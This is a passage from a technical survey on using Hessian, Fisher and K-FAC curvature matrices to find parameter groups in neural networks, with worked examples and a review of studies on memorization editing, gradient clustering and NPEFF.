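As in the two-weight network, the rescaling direction is tangent to a curve of weights that all compute the same function. Matveev and colleagues prove that their behavioural Hessian gives such a direction a score of zero for every hidden ReLU unit, and the zeros in the table are an instance of this result. The other scores depend on how the product is split between the two weights, so they would differ for the same function with a = 4 and b = 1.

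The Hessian's nonzero score follows from the gradient alone. Kunin and colleagues derive an identity that relates the Hessian to the gradient for a rescaling symmetry like this one. For our network, it gives a rescaling score of −gₐ/a, where gₐ is the derivative of the loss with respect to a. With the original labels, gₐ is −0.072 and the score is 0.072/2 = 0.036. After the label change, gₐ is 1.928 and the score is −0.964. Both scores match the values we calculated from R.

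*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) gives a more general identity for how the gradient and Hessian terms cancel along such a curve. On the curve (2t, 2/t), the Hessian score of the velocity and the product of the gradient with the acceleration must sum to zero.

At t = 1 the velocity is (2, −2) and the acceleration is (0, 4). With the original labels, the gradient's part is −0.072 × 4 = −0.288, so the Hessian score of the velocity must be 0.288. Dividing by the velocity's squared length, 8, gives 0.036 again.

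This can change which groups a researcher keeps. After the label change, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1.25, 0.27 and −0.96. Someone who keeps the two largest by absolute value would keep the path and the rescaling direction and discard c, even though c affects the predictions and rescaling does not. Grouping by the Hessian would then make rescaling a parameter group of its own, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this kind of freedom in the parameters obscures the features a network computes.

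## Groups from the averaged matrix: eigenvectors and K-FAC components

In real networks, as in the three-weight network, researchers treat single eigenvectors of an averaged matrix, or the span of several, as parameter groups. Every symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors, so this procedure always returns groups, even if the network contains no mechanisms that match them.

### Overlapping mechanisms

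The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are orthogonal, but the weight directions that two mechanisms use need not be. Suppose half of the inputs depend on a direction u₁ and the other half on a direction u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are unit vectors 60 degrees apart. If each direction has a score of 1 on its own inputs, the averaged matrix is ½(u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ). Its eigenvectors point along u₁ + u₂, with eigenvalue 0.75, and u₁ − u₂, with eigenvalue 0.25, so neither matches the direction that either mechanism uses.

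A different network, with 75% of its inputs depending on the halfway direction and 25% on the difference, would produce exactly the same averaged matrix. No analysis of that matrix can distinguish the two networks, which is another reason to use per-example matrices.

### Close eigenvalues

As the three-weight network showed, eigenvectors with close eigenvalues can turn a long way when the data change slightly. Let A be the averaged matrix and A + E the matrix from a slightly different set of inputs. Let λₖ be the k-th largest eigenvalue of A, δ the gap λₖ − λₖ₊₁, and θ the largest angle between the leading k-dimensional subspaces of the two matrices. A common form of the Davis-Kahan theorem, a standard result in linear algebra, is

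sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/δ,

where ‖E‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E. In words, a leading subspace is stable if the change in the matrix is much smaller than the gap between the eigenvalues inside the subspace and those outside it. If the change is more than half the gap, the theorem guarantees nothing.

The same network illustrates both cases. With the plain Gauss-Newton matrix, the gap between the two largest eigenvalues is 15.1, and adding a second copy of the input (0, 1) gives ‖E‖ = 1. By the theorem, the leading eigenvector can turn by at most 7.6 degrees, and it turns by less than one degree. With the Fisher, the gap is 0.101 and the same extra input gives ‖E‖ = 0.25, so the theorem gives no limit, and the eigenvector turns by 38 degrees.

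The plane that contains both the path and c stays the same in both cases. So a leading subspace can be reliable even if the eigenvectors inside it are not, provided the cutoff falls at a wide gap between eigenvalues. Most of a network's eigenvalues lie close together near zero, so the individual eigenvectors there are close to arbitrary.

### What the leading eigenvectors encode

Papyan traced the largest eigenvalues of image classifiers to class averages of gradients by splitting the GGN into parts. For each image he computed the gradient for every possible label, as in the exact calculation of the Fisher. He then grouped the gradients by the image's class and the hypothetical label, which gave three main parts:

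- the averages for each class;
- the differences between those class averages and the averages for each pair of class and label;
- the variation among images within each pair.

He removed one part at a time to find out which eigenvalues each part causes. In VGG11, a convolutional network with 28 million parameters, removing the class averages from the GGN eliminated the C largest eigenvalues, where C is the number of classes. Removing the differences between pairs eliminated a separate cluster of about C² eigenvalues, and removing the variation within pairs eliminated the main mass of the spectrum.

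He did the same with the Hessian of the training loss. Removing the GGN made the large eigenvalues disappear, while removing the residual term R considerably shrank the mass of small eigenvalues. This supports the earlier expectation that R matters least for the leading subspace.

These results suggest that a classifier's leading eigenvectors correspond more to its output classes than to its mechanisms. A network that recognizes cats by their ears and one that recognizes them by their fur would both have a leading direction associated with the class "cat". A mechanism that serves many classes, such as an edge detector, may not have its own leading direction. This tendency is probably strongest near the output. In eight-layer fully connected networks, Papyan found that the class averages of both the activations and the backpropagated gradients stood out more clearly in deeper layers.

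Leading eigenvectors within a layer can also reflect something even less specific, the layer's average input. *Dissecting Hessian* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained from different random initializations. The weights of such networks are usually nearly orthogonal, yet the leading eigenspaces of their layer-wise Hessians overlapped strongly. The overlap peaked when the number of eigenvectors equaled the layer's number of outputs, for example 120 in one layer of a small convolutional network.

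ReLU outputs are never negative, so a layer that receives them has a large average input, which dominates the matrix of input second moments. The matrix's leading eigenvector v₁ therefore points roughly along the average input. Wu and colleagues found that the leading eigenvectors of the layer's Hessian, reshaped to match the weight matrix, were close to u v₁ᵀ for different output directions u.

For a layer with m outputs, the first m eigenvectors then span every matrix of the form u v₁ᵀ. The overlap between two networks is therefore the squared cosine between their v₁ vectors, regardless of the choice of output directions. Vectors without negative entries often point in similar directions, so the high overlap does not show that the networks learned the same mechanisms. With batch normalization, the input matrix was much further from having a single dominant direction, and this structure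 often weakened or disappeared.

The leading Hessian eigenvectors are also related to weight size. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compares the span of the k leading eigenvectors with the span of the k largest weights. It measures overlap as the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces, which is about k/P if k of the P parameters are chosen at random. For a network with over 11 million parameters trained on ImageNet, the overlap was up to 1,000 times the chance level.

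With k = 1,000 and 11 million parameters, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.00009, so even 1,000 times chance is an overlap of only 0.09. The eigenvectors overlap with the large weights more than chance would predict, but a list of those weights could not replace them.

### Counting directions with the recovery rank

To count the eigenvectors needed to recover a network's performance, Matveev and colleagues projected its weights onto the leading eigenvectors of the plain Gauss-Newton matrix. If θ* is the trained weight vector, θ₀ a reference point and Πₖ the projection onto the k leading eigenvectors, the reconstructed weights are

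θₖ = θ₀ + Πₖ(θ* − θ₀).

The recovery rank is the smallest k for which the reconstructed network reaches a chosen level of performance.

In the teacher-student experiment described earlier, each network had ten inputs, ten outputs and one hidden layer of ReLU units. The students had between 3 and 20 hidden units, and the reference point was zero. Matveev and colleagues calculated the drop from 10.8 to 1.7 extra directions per added neuron by assuming that the trend changes at the teacher's width of ten. When they instead estimated the width at which the trend changes from the data, they got 9.5, with a 90% interval from 8.6 to 11.3.

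This is good evidence that the size of the leading subspace can reflect the complexity of a task. But the result depends on the error tolerance, since the rank kept growing with width at tight tolerances. Matveev and colleagues attribute this growth to the many directions with small but nonzero curvature, which begin to matter when the reconstruction must be very accurate.

On MNIST, the rank kept growing, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, across networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 160 units each. The researchers interpret this as a sign that wider networks have more directions that affect behaviour. However, test accuracy rose only from 95.3% to 96.9% between the narrowest and widest networks, so the additional directions contributed little to performance.

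The MNIST experiment used the initial weights instead of zero as the reference point, which may explain part of the result. The same choice made the curve level off less in the teacher-student experiment. The MNIST result also comes from only one training run per width and covers accuracies only up to 92%, about what a linear classifier achieves.

Sorting the directions differently had a large effect in the teacher-student experiment. Let cⱼ be the component of θ* − θ₀ along eigenvector j, and λⱼ its eigenvalue. To second order, leaving out a set of directions gives a behavioural loss of

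½ Σ λⱼcⱼ²,

where the sum runs over the omitted directions. The best choice for a given k is therefore to keep the directions with the largest λⱼcⱼ², not those with the largest λⱼ. This ordering approximately halved the recovery rank.

A direction can have a large eigenvalue even if the trained weights have almost no component along it. For example, the weight c in the three-weight network ranked first under the empirical Fisher but was zero. The eigenvalue alone is suited to asking what would happen if the weights changed. For finding the parts that produce the current behaviour, λⱼcⱼ² seems more suitable, although it depends on the reference point.

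These results don't show that single eigenvectors are mechanisms. Each eigenvector can combine weights from every hidden unit, and storing one takes as much memory as storing the whole network. Matveev and colleagues also removed individual weights or whole neurons from the students. The number of parameters they had to keep continued to grow as the students became wider than the teacher, which suggests that the redundancy does not align with individual weights or neurons.

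Part of that difference disappeared when they refitted the output layer after each removal. The number of parameters they had to keep when removing whole neurons then stopped growing with width. Some of the redundancy was therefore in the neurons, but removing it required adjusting the remaining neurons.

### K-FAC step by step

Computing exact eigenvectors is practical only for small networks. For large ones, researchers usually approximate the Fisher, and each approximation limits which groups can appear.

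The usual starting point is a block-diagonal approximation, which sets every entry that connects two layers to zero. Each eigenvector then lies within one layer, or can be chosen to if two layers share an eigenvalue. As a result, a mechanism that spans two layers can appear only as separate pieces.

The scores can also be badly wrong. In the three-weight network, the path has the largest effect on the output and scored 16 under the plain Gauss-Newton matrix, while rescaling has no first-order effect and scored 0. If a and b are in different layers, the block-diagonal version gives both changes a score of 8.

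The missing entries may be small for models with many output classes. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that the off-diagonal blocks become negligible relative to the diagonal blocks as the number of classes grows. The proof covers linear models and networks with one hidden layer at random initialization, so it may not apply to a trained transformer.

K-FAC then simplifies the block for each layer. Let a layer multiply its input activations a by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output. On one example, the gradient with respect to W is the matrix gaᵀ. The layer's exact Fisher block is the average of

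ggᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ,

where ⊗ is the Kronecker product. K-FAC replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages:

F_W ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = average of ggᵀ and A = average of aaᵀ.

The K-FAC approximation equals the exact block if ggᵀ and aaᵀ are uncorrelated. G and A also take far less memory than the exact block. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact block has a trillion entries, while G and A together have two million.

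If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, then uvᵀ is an eigenvector of G ⊗ A with eigenvalue λμ. It has the same shape as W and can serve as a component of W. Each such component reads one input direction, v, and writes to one output direction, u, so a mechanism that reads two input directions and writes each to a different output direction must appear as at least two components.

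K-FAC also doesn't preserve which inputs go with which outputs. Suppose 60% of examples have a = (1, 0) and g = (1, 0), and the other 40% have a = (0, 1) and g = (0, 1). The table shows the scores of the four components.

| Component | Exact score | K-FAC score |
|---|---|---|
| reads input 1, writes output 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| reads input 1, writes output 2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| reads input 2, writes output 1 | 0 | 0.24 |
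| reads input 2, writes output 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

K-FAC ranks a component that matters for 40% of the examples below two that matter for none.

Eigenvalue correction, or EK-FAC, keeps the components but computes their scores directly. For each component uvᵀ, it averages (uᵀg)²(vᵀa)² over the examples. In the example above, this recovers the exact scores. EK-FAC does not correct the directions, so it still cannot recover true eigenvectors that do not have the form uvᵀ.

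### How much error each step adds

The evidence on K-FAC's accuracy is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that it approximated the leading eigenvalues and eigenspaces of a small fully connected network reasonably well. Papyan found that K-FAC's large eigenvalues were badly misaligned with those of the exact matrix in networks with eight layers of 2,048 units. He proposed computing a separate Kronecker product for each class and averaging them, which gave much better agreement, especially in deeper layers. If the two kinds of input in the 60/40 example were two classes, this method would give the exact matrix.

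Hong and colleagues measured the error from each approximation step, starting from the Hessian of the training loss. They trained small networks with tanh activations on 8 × 8 images of digits. They multiplied the training gradients by each approximation's inverse and then by the exact Hessian, and measured how far the results were from the original gradients. The table gives each step's share of the total error for a network of depth 8 and width 16.

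| Step | Share after 10 epochs (%) | Share after 100 epochs (%) | Share after 1,000 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| GGN to block-diagonal GGN | 6.7 | 12.6 | 8.3 |
| Block-diagonal GGN to EK-FAC | 29.6 | 26.8 | 50.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 58.1 | 41.0 |

At every stage, most of the error came from the two Kronecker steps. EK-FAC and K-FAC use the same components, so the last row reflects wrong scores rather than wrong directions. Anyone who sorts K-FAC components by score would therefore benefit from using EK-FAC. The directions matched those of the exact blocks less well in deeper networks.

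An approximation that adds little to this error can still matter when the matrix is used. Hong and colleagues also used each matrix to estimate how removing training examples would change the model's predictions, and compared the estimates with the actual changes in retrained models. After 1,000 epochs, dropping the connections between layers accounted for 8% of the matrix error but 47% of the loss in the accuracy of these estimates. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the GGN accounted for 3.5% of the matrix error and 72% of the loss in accuracy.

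These percentages do not transfer directly to parameter groups, because the error measure uses inverses and so gives extra weight to small eigenvalues. The results are most relevant to methods that rely on those eigenvalues. The networks were also tiny, and none was a transformer.

### Separating memorized text from other abilities

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* relies on that part. It applies K-FAC to OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data, and computes G and A for the feedforward layers from about 20 million tokens of text. The researchers drew the labels from the model's own predictions, so the matrix approximates the Fisher rather than the empirical Fisher.

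They first tested whether memorized text uses different components from other text by projecting the activations entering a layer onto the eigenvectors of A. At layer 22 of the 7-billion-parameter model, the lowest-scoring half of the eigenvectors responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

They then edited the weights. The edit expresses a weight matrix W as a sum of components,

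W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ,

and sorts them by λᵢμⱼ. It keeps components from the top of the list until their scores add up to a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. For the 7B model, the researchers kept 60% of the total in two of the three weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. This ordering ignores the coefficients Cᵢⱼ. Sorting by λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² would be the counterpart of the ordering that halved the recovery rank for Matveev and colleagues.

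The paper compares the edit with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorized text and other text to learn which individual weights to switch off, so that the loss rises on the memorized text and stays low on the rest. The other uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which also splits W into components that each read one direction and write one direction, and sorts them by how much they contribute to the size of W, without using any data.

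The table shows how often each model still reproduced a memorized passage exactly. The web passages each have 48 tokens to complete and come from the same source as those used to train BalancedSubnet and tune the K-FAC edit. The historical quotations each have 8 tokens to complete, and the researchers used them only for testing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

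| Model and edit | Web passages reproduced (%) | Quotations reproduced (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5 | 98.5 | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0 | 57.0 | 25.41 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8 | 27.7 | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2 | 39.6 | 26.94 |

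All three edits suppressed the web passages, but K-FAC and SVD generalized to the quotations much better than BalancedSubnet did. K-FAC had lower perplexity than BalancedSubnet on the 7B model but higher perplexity on the 1B model. The passages may still be in the weights. Changing the position of the prompt after the K-FAC edit roughly doubled the average length of the exact match, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and the paper does not claim to have removed the memories completely.

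The same method worked on vision transformers. The researchers trained a model with 86 million parameters on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels, which the model could learn only by memorizing.

| Vision transformer | Random labels reproduced (%) | True labels recovered (%) | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6 | 10.5 | 67.0 |
| SVD | 3.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 |
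| K-FAC | 3.5 | 66.5 | 71.7 |

After the K-FAC edit, the model correctly labeled two thirds of the images whose random labels it had learned. This suggests the edit removed weights that had been overriding a working classifier. The edit also improved accuracy on new images.

The components deleted from the language model did more than store text. The next table shows how much of the 7B model's original performance remained after the K-FAC edit.

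| Type of task | Performance kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 |

The loss in mathematics seems to be mainly in calculation. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. On a test of university-level subjects, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Accuracy hardly fell on common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, but it fell by as much as 78% on rare ones, such as a company's chief executive.

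The low-scoring components are therefore a large collection of weight directions that recitation, arithmetic and rare facts all depend on, rather than a memorization mechanism. The paper suggests that arithmetic may suffer because the model has memorized individual problems or because precise calculation needs specialized directions, but its experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

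### How much curvature adds

The SVD results make it less clear that the edit succeeds because of curvature. On the 7B model, SVD did slightly better than K-FAC on the web passages and on perplexity. It did 1.4 percentage points worse on the quotations, which is within the sampling error for 512 quotations. K-FAC had a clearer advantage under a looser criterion that also counts near-exact copies, with 23.8% against 30.4% for SVD.

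On the 1B model, K-FAC was ahead by 12 points on the quotations, far more than sampling error would explain, and its perplexity was slightly lower. Curvature seems to help there, but the language-model comparison does not isolate its effect because the researchers tuned each method separately. On the 7B model, for example, the SVD edit changed layer 21 while K-FAC changed layers 23 to 25. The vision transformer provides better evidence because both methods worked best on the same two layers. K-FAC recovered 7.6 points more of the true labels there, and its validation accuracy was 3.9 points higher.

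Even if K-FAC clearly outperformed SVD, that would not show that the gradients matter, because K-FAC combines G, which comes from gradients, with A, which comes only from activations. Memorized text was found to respond more strongly to low-scoring directions, but those directions are eigenvectors of A alone, and G affects only their order. The stronger response may therefore occur because memorized text produces unusual activations. Comparing K-FAC with an edit to the same layers that sorts input directions by the eigenvalues of A would show how much the gradients contribute.

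### Dilution, not cancellation

Deleting low-curvature components removes memorized text, even though earlier research found that the loss curves sharply around individual memorized examples. The paper's explanation is that the sharp directions differ between examples and "largely cancel in the average", while directions that many inputs share add up.

A direction's score under the Fisher is never negative on any example, so scores cannot cancel when they are averaged. If a direction has a score of s on one example in n and zero on the others, its average score is s/n. Off-diagonal entries can have opposite signs and cancel, but the eigenvalues of the averaged matrix always add up to the average of the eigenvalue sums for the single examples. The sharp curvature of memorized examples remains in the averaged matrix, spread thinly over many directions.

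The difference matters for predicting where a component will rank. Suppose a direction scores 1,000 on the 48 tokens of a memorized passage and zero on the rest of a sample of 20 million tokens. Its average score is 0.0024, far below that of a direction that scores 1 on every token. But if the passage occurs 1,000 times in the sample, the average rises to 2.4, so the memorized direction ranks first and deleting low-scoring components would leave it in place.

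Dilution also explains the damage to arithmetic and rare facts. A direction that stores one passage and a direction that performs a general calculation on a small share of the text both have low scores, because few of the sampled tokens use them. The average therefore can't be used to distinguish the two.

Confidence may lower the scores of memorized text further, because the Fisher gives little weight to near-certain predictions. In K-FAC, this affects only G, because A weights every token's activations equally. Repeating the edit with the plain Gauss-Newton matrix, which does not depend on the model's confidence, would show whether the memorized directions rank low because they are rare or because its predictions are near-certain.

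## Groups from single examples: factorized Fishers and clustered gradients

In the earlier example, half of the inputs used a direction u₁ and the other half used a direction u₂ 60 degrees away, and neither was an eigenvector of the averaged matrix. But each input's own matrix is either u₁u₁ᵀ or u₂u₂ᵀ, and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is the direction that input uses.

One can recover the two directions even if every input uses both. Suppose the matrix for example i is aᵢu₁u₁ᵀ + bᵢu₂u₂ᵀ, and the ratio of aᵢ to bᵢ differs between at least two examples. Any two rank-one matrices whose linear combinations give every example's matrix exactly must be multiples of u₁u₁ᵀ and u₂u₂ᵀ, because the examples' matrices span the same two-dimensional space as u₁u₁ᵀ and u₂u₂ᵀ, and a combination αu₁u₁ᵀ + βu₂u₂ᵀ has rank one only if α or β is zero. Unlike eigenvectors, the recovered directions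 do not have to be orthogonal.

### Clustering gradients

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that language models learn discrete skills, and they look for them by clustering gradients. For each token, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and rescale it to length one. They then measure the angle between every pair of gradients and group tokens whose gradients point in similar directions. The idea is that predictions that rely on the same module of the network should have similar gradients for that module's weights.

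The outer product of a rescaled gradient with itself is the example's empirical Fisher, scaled to unit norm. Gradient clustering therefore compares per-example empirical Fishers, except that it also distinguishes a gradient from its negative. The rescaling removes the extra weight that the empirical Fisher gives to errors.

Michaud and colleagues clustered 10,000 tokens that the smallest model in the Pythia family of language models predicted with a probability above 0.9. Many of the 400 clusters, but not all, had a coherent theme. In one, the model continued numerical sequences, so the next tokens were different numbers. Most clusters involved predicting a single token, but after inspecting them, Michaud and colleagues concluded that the model usually predicted it for a coherent reason.

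We would expect many single-token clusters even if the underlying mechanisms differed. If the model gives the correct token a probability of q, the loss gradient is, up to sign, 1 − q times the difference between the gradient of that token's logit and a weighted average of the other logits' gradients. The loss gradients of all examples with the same correct token therefore include the gradient of the same logit, which is likely to make these loss gradients similar in the last layers.

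The method also assumes that each prediction relies on a single mechanism. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, after traits controlled by one gene, and say the assumption is likely unrealistic. When they compared Pythia models of increasing size, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes instead of dropping at one, which suggests that most predictions are polygenic, meaning they rely on several skills. They add that learning might not be discrete at all.

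Suppose u₁ and u₂ are 60 degrees apart, as before, and an example uses both to raise the same logit. Its gradient lies along u₁ + u₂, 30 degrees from each, but clustering has to assign it to one of the two groups. If such examples make up half of the u₁ cluster, the cluster's average gradient is 15 degrees away from u₁.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applies variants of this method to Pythia-70M, clustering text contexts by their activations, their gradients or both. It then searches for a circuit for each cluster, producing thousands of circuits. The paper leaves open how to evaluate the clusters. According to Matena and Raffel, both studies used only confident, correct predictions because of the single-mechanism assumption. If a text has several plausible continuations, for example, there should be at least one mechanism for each. They add that this restriction favours simple linguistic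 behaviours.

### Factorizing per-example Fishers

Matena and Raffel developed non-negative per-example Fisher factorization, or NPEFF, to allow several mechanisms per example. They start with the Fisher for one input,

F(x) = GᵀG,

where G has one row for each possible label, equal to the gradient of that label's log-probability times the square root of its probability. When there are too many labels to compute every row, the researchers combine the rows with random weights and compute a gradient for each combination. The outer products of these gradients equal the Fisher on average, and every label can contribute.

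Each row still has as many entries as the model has parameters. A random projection compresses it to about 8,000 or 16,000 numbers while approximately preserving the inner products between rows. The researchers then rescale each example's Fisher to a Frobenius norm of one and look for C components that minimize

Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼhⱼᵀ‖², with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

The vector hⱼ is the direction of component j, and Wᵢⱼ is the component's coefficient on example i. The algorithm alternates between updating the coefficients and the directions. It works with the compressed rows, so it never has to store a full matrix.

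The directions are in the compressed space, so the researchers convert them back to parameter space. They use compressed sensing, which looks for a vector with few nonzero entries whose projection matches hⱼ. To be recovered exactly from 16,192 numbers, the vector must have fewer than 16,192 nonzero entries, which is less than 0.005% of the parameters of the 360-million-parameter model they studied. They expect the directions to be this sparse because many parameters consistently have insignificant gradients. We think this assumption is demanding. They test whether the recovered directions have the expected effects, but they do not directly test whether the original directions are this sparse.

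How well the factorization can represent several mechanisms depends on which logits they affect. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are now orthogonal and each raises the logit of a different token, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.1. The example's Fisher is then

0.09u₁u₁ᵀ + 0.09u₂u₂ᵀ − 0.01(u₁u₂ᵀ + u₂u₁ᵀ),

which is close to a non-negative sum of two components. If both directions raise the same logit by the same amount, the Fisher is proportional to (u₁ + u₂)(u₁ + u₂)ᵀ. The best fit with u₁u₁ᵀ and u₂u₂ᵀ then misses half of the matrix's squared norm, and an exact fit requires a third component along u₁ + u₂. NPEFF may therefore learn a component for a combination of mechanisms that often act together on the same prediction.

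With two classes, every per-example Fisher has rank one, so all combinations are of this kind. On a two-class task, 512 components left 39% of the squared norm unexplained on the examples used to fit them and 40% on new examples. With 2,048 components, these figures fell to 32% and 36%.

### What the rescaling discards

Because of the rescaling, the coefficients describe the composition of each example's Fisher but not its size. Suppose a component has a coefficient of 0.5 on two examples whose Fishers had norms of 1 and 0.001 before rescaling. If the component is orthogonal to the others, a small step along it changes the predictions about 1,000 times as much on the first example as on the second, measured by KL divergence. To rank examples by how much the component affects them, one would have to multiply each coefficient by the Fisher's original norm.

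For a network with a single logit, the plain Gauss-Newton matrix, the Fisher and EF are all multiples of JᵀJ on any one input, so rescaling also makes them identical. In the three-weight network, for example, all three would give the path for the input (1, 0), c for (0, 1) and a mixture of the two for (1, 1). The network's confidence and the labels would not affect these directions, although they determined which direction ranked first in the averaged matrices.

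### Do the components have a theme?

Matena and Raffel tested NPEFF on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, with four tasks:

- SST2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative;
- Yahoo Answers, which asks for the topic of a question;
- CLINC150, which asks what a user's request is about;
- TriviaQA, which asks for the answer to a trivia question.

They learned 512 components for SST2 and CLINC150, and 2,048 for the other two. They asked people whether groups of five examples had a common theme. Half the groups contained the examples with the highest coefficients for a component, and the other half were random. People saw a theme in 78% of the component groups for Yahoo Answers and 90% for TriviaQA, compared with 3% and 1% of the random groups. Gemini 3 Thinking, a language model, identified a theme in 96% and 88% of the component groups and in none of the random ones.

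This is good evidence that a component's top examples have something in common. But the raters did not see groups from other methods, so the ratings do not show that NPEFF finds clearer themes than those methods do. A theme can also come from similar wording. For instance, the top examples of one TriviaQA component are all questions about the year a famous person died.

A plausible theme may not fully describe a component. For one SST2 component, the 128 top examples all received a positive prediction, and 106 named a person, usually an actor or director. Both properties matter, because rewriting the reviews to be negative reduced the average coefficient from 0.192 to 0.014, and removing the names reduced it to 0.094. But the researchers also wrote new reviews that praised an actor or director by name and had a coefficient of zero.

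The components also depend somewhat on the random starting point. When Matena and Raffel matched components from different runs, the cosine similarity of their directions on SST2 averaged 0.93 with 32 components and 0.85 with 512. On CLINC150 it stayed above 0.9. General components tended to split into more specific ones as the number of components increased, so there is no single correct number of groups.

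### Changing only the matrix

G-NPEFF, a variant of NPEFF, uses the same algorithm but replaces each example's Fisher with the outer product of a single gradient, the gradient of the log-probability of the model's predicted label. When the prediction is correct, this outer product is the example's empirical Fisher. Comparing NPEFF with G-NPEFF is therefore the closest we know of to a controlled test of how the output metric affects parameter groups.

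To compare them, Matena and Raffel looked at the top 16 examples of each component. They call a component prediction-tuned if the model makes the same prediction on all 16. They were most interested in components whose top examples all have the same correct label but not the same prediction. Such a component reflects something relevant to the task, but other mechanisms outweigh it on some examples. Matena and Raffel consider these components the clearest sign that a method has separated several mechanisms behind one prediction.

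| Task | Possible outputs | Prediction-tuned, NPEFF (%) | Prediction-tuned, G-NPEFF (%) | Tuned only to the correct label, NPEFF (%) | Tuned only to the correct label, G-NPEFF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 69.1 | 69.5 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 35.7 | 94.7 | 1.9 | 0.34 |
| CLINC150 | 151 | 22.9 | 87.1 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| TriviaQA | whole vocabulary | 27.4 | 85.7 | – | – |

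On SST2, the two methods should give the same result, because with two classes their matrices for an example differ only by a factor that the rescaling removes. The small differences in the first row therefore come from noise rather than the metric. With GPT-2 Medium, both methods gave 67.0% and 16.0%.

With ten classes, only a minority of NPEFF's components were prediction-tuned, compared with nearly all of G-NPEFF's. The result also held on Yahoo Answers for a larger, 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model (20.9% against 89.8%) and for GPT-2 Medium (16.9% against 95.1%). We think this is strong evidence that the matrix changes the groups.

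The data show that the matrices agree for two classes and can differ widely for ten, but not that the gap keeps growing with more classes. Matena and Raffel describe G-NPEFF as increasingly biased towards the predicted class as the number of classes grows. NPEFF's share of components tuned only to the correct label was about 6 times as high as G-NPEFF's with 10 classes and 11 times as high with 151. But the difference in the share of prediction-tuned components was 59 percentage points with 10 classes, 64 with 151 and 58 with the whole vocabulary. The tasks also differ in ways other than the number of classes.

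The likely cause is that G-NPEFF's matrix, like EF, gives a score of zero to any change that only moves probability among the other labels.

This test covers only part of the difference between F and EF. The rescaling removes EF's error weighting, and G-NPEFF uses the model's predicted label instead of the dataset's. Using the dataset's labels without rescaling could produce very different groups, especially on examples the model gets wrong.

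The components also depend on how the Fisher is estimated. When Matena and Raffel sampled eight labels per example on CLINC150 instead of using eight random combinations of all labels, the share of components tuned only to the correct label fell from 20.5% to 11.3%. They explain that sampling can miss the correct label when the model gives it a low probability.

However, a higher-rank matrix is not always much better. On TriviaQA, reducing each estimated Fisher to its single leading direction before factorizing it gave components with a similarity of about 0.75 to those from the full estimate. Changing only the random seed gave a similarity of about 0.88. Much of the information may therefore lie in one direction per example, but this direction need not be the gradient of the predicted label.

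The Fisher takes longer to compute than a gradient. On Yahoo Answers, it took about 3.5 seconds per example on one graphics processor, compared with 0.4 seconds. Matena and Raffel recommend G-NPEFF when there are few classes or the model is nearly certain of most predictions, because the two matrices then contain similar information.

### Testing the directions by changing the weights

Matena and Raffel tested whether a component's direction in weight space matters for its top examples, since a common theme among those examples does not show that it does. They removed most of the direction's overlap with other components, then moved the model's weights a distance of 20 along it. They divided the average KL divergence on the component's 16 top examples by the average on random examples, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the move affected the top examples no more than random ones. They tried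 both signs of each direction and kept the higher ratio.

The table compares NPEFF and G-NPEFF with two other methods that use the gradient of the predicted label. The first clusters the gradients and moves the weights along each cluster's average. The second applies singular value decomposition to all the gradients together.

| Method | SST2 | Yahoo Answers | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
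| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| G-NPEFF | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| SVD of the gradients | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

For NPEFF, the Fishers of the top examples had slightly smaller norms than those of random examples, with average ratios between 0.82 and 0.95, so the top examples were not simply more sensitive to all changes. The directions therefore have a specific effect on the examples associated with them.

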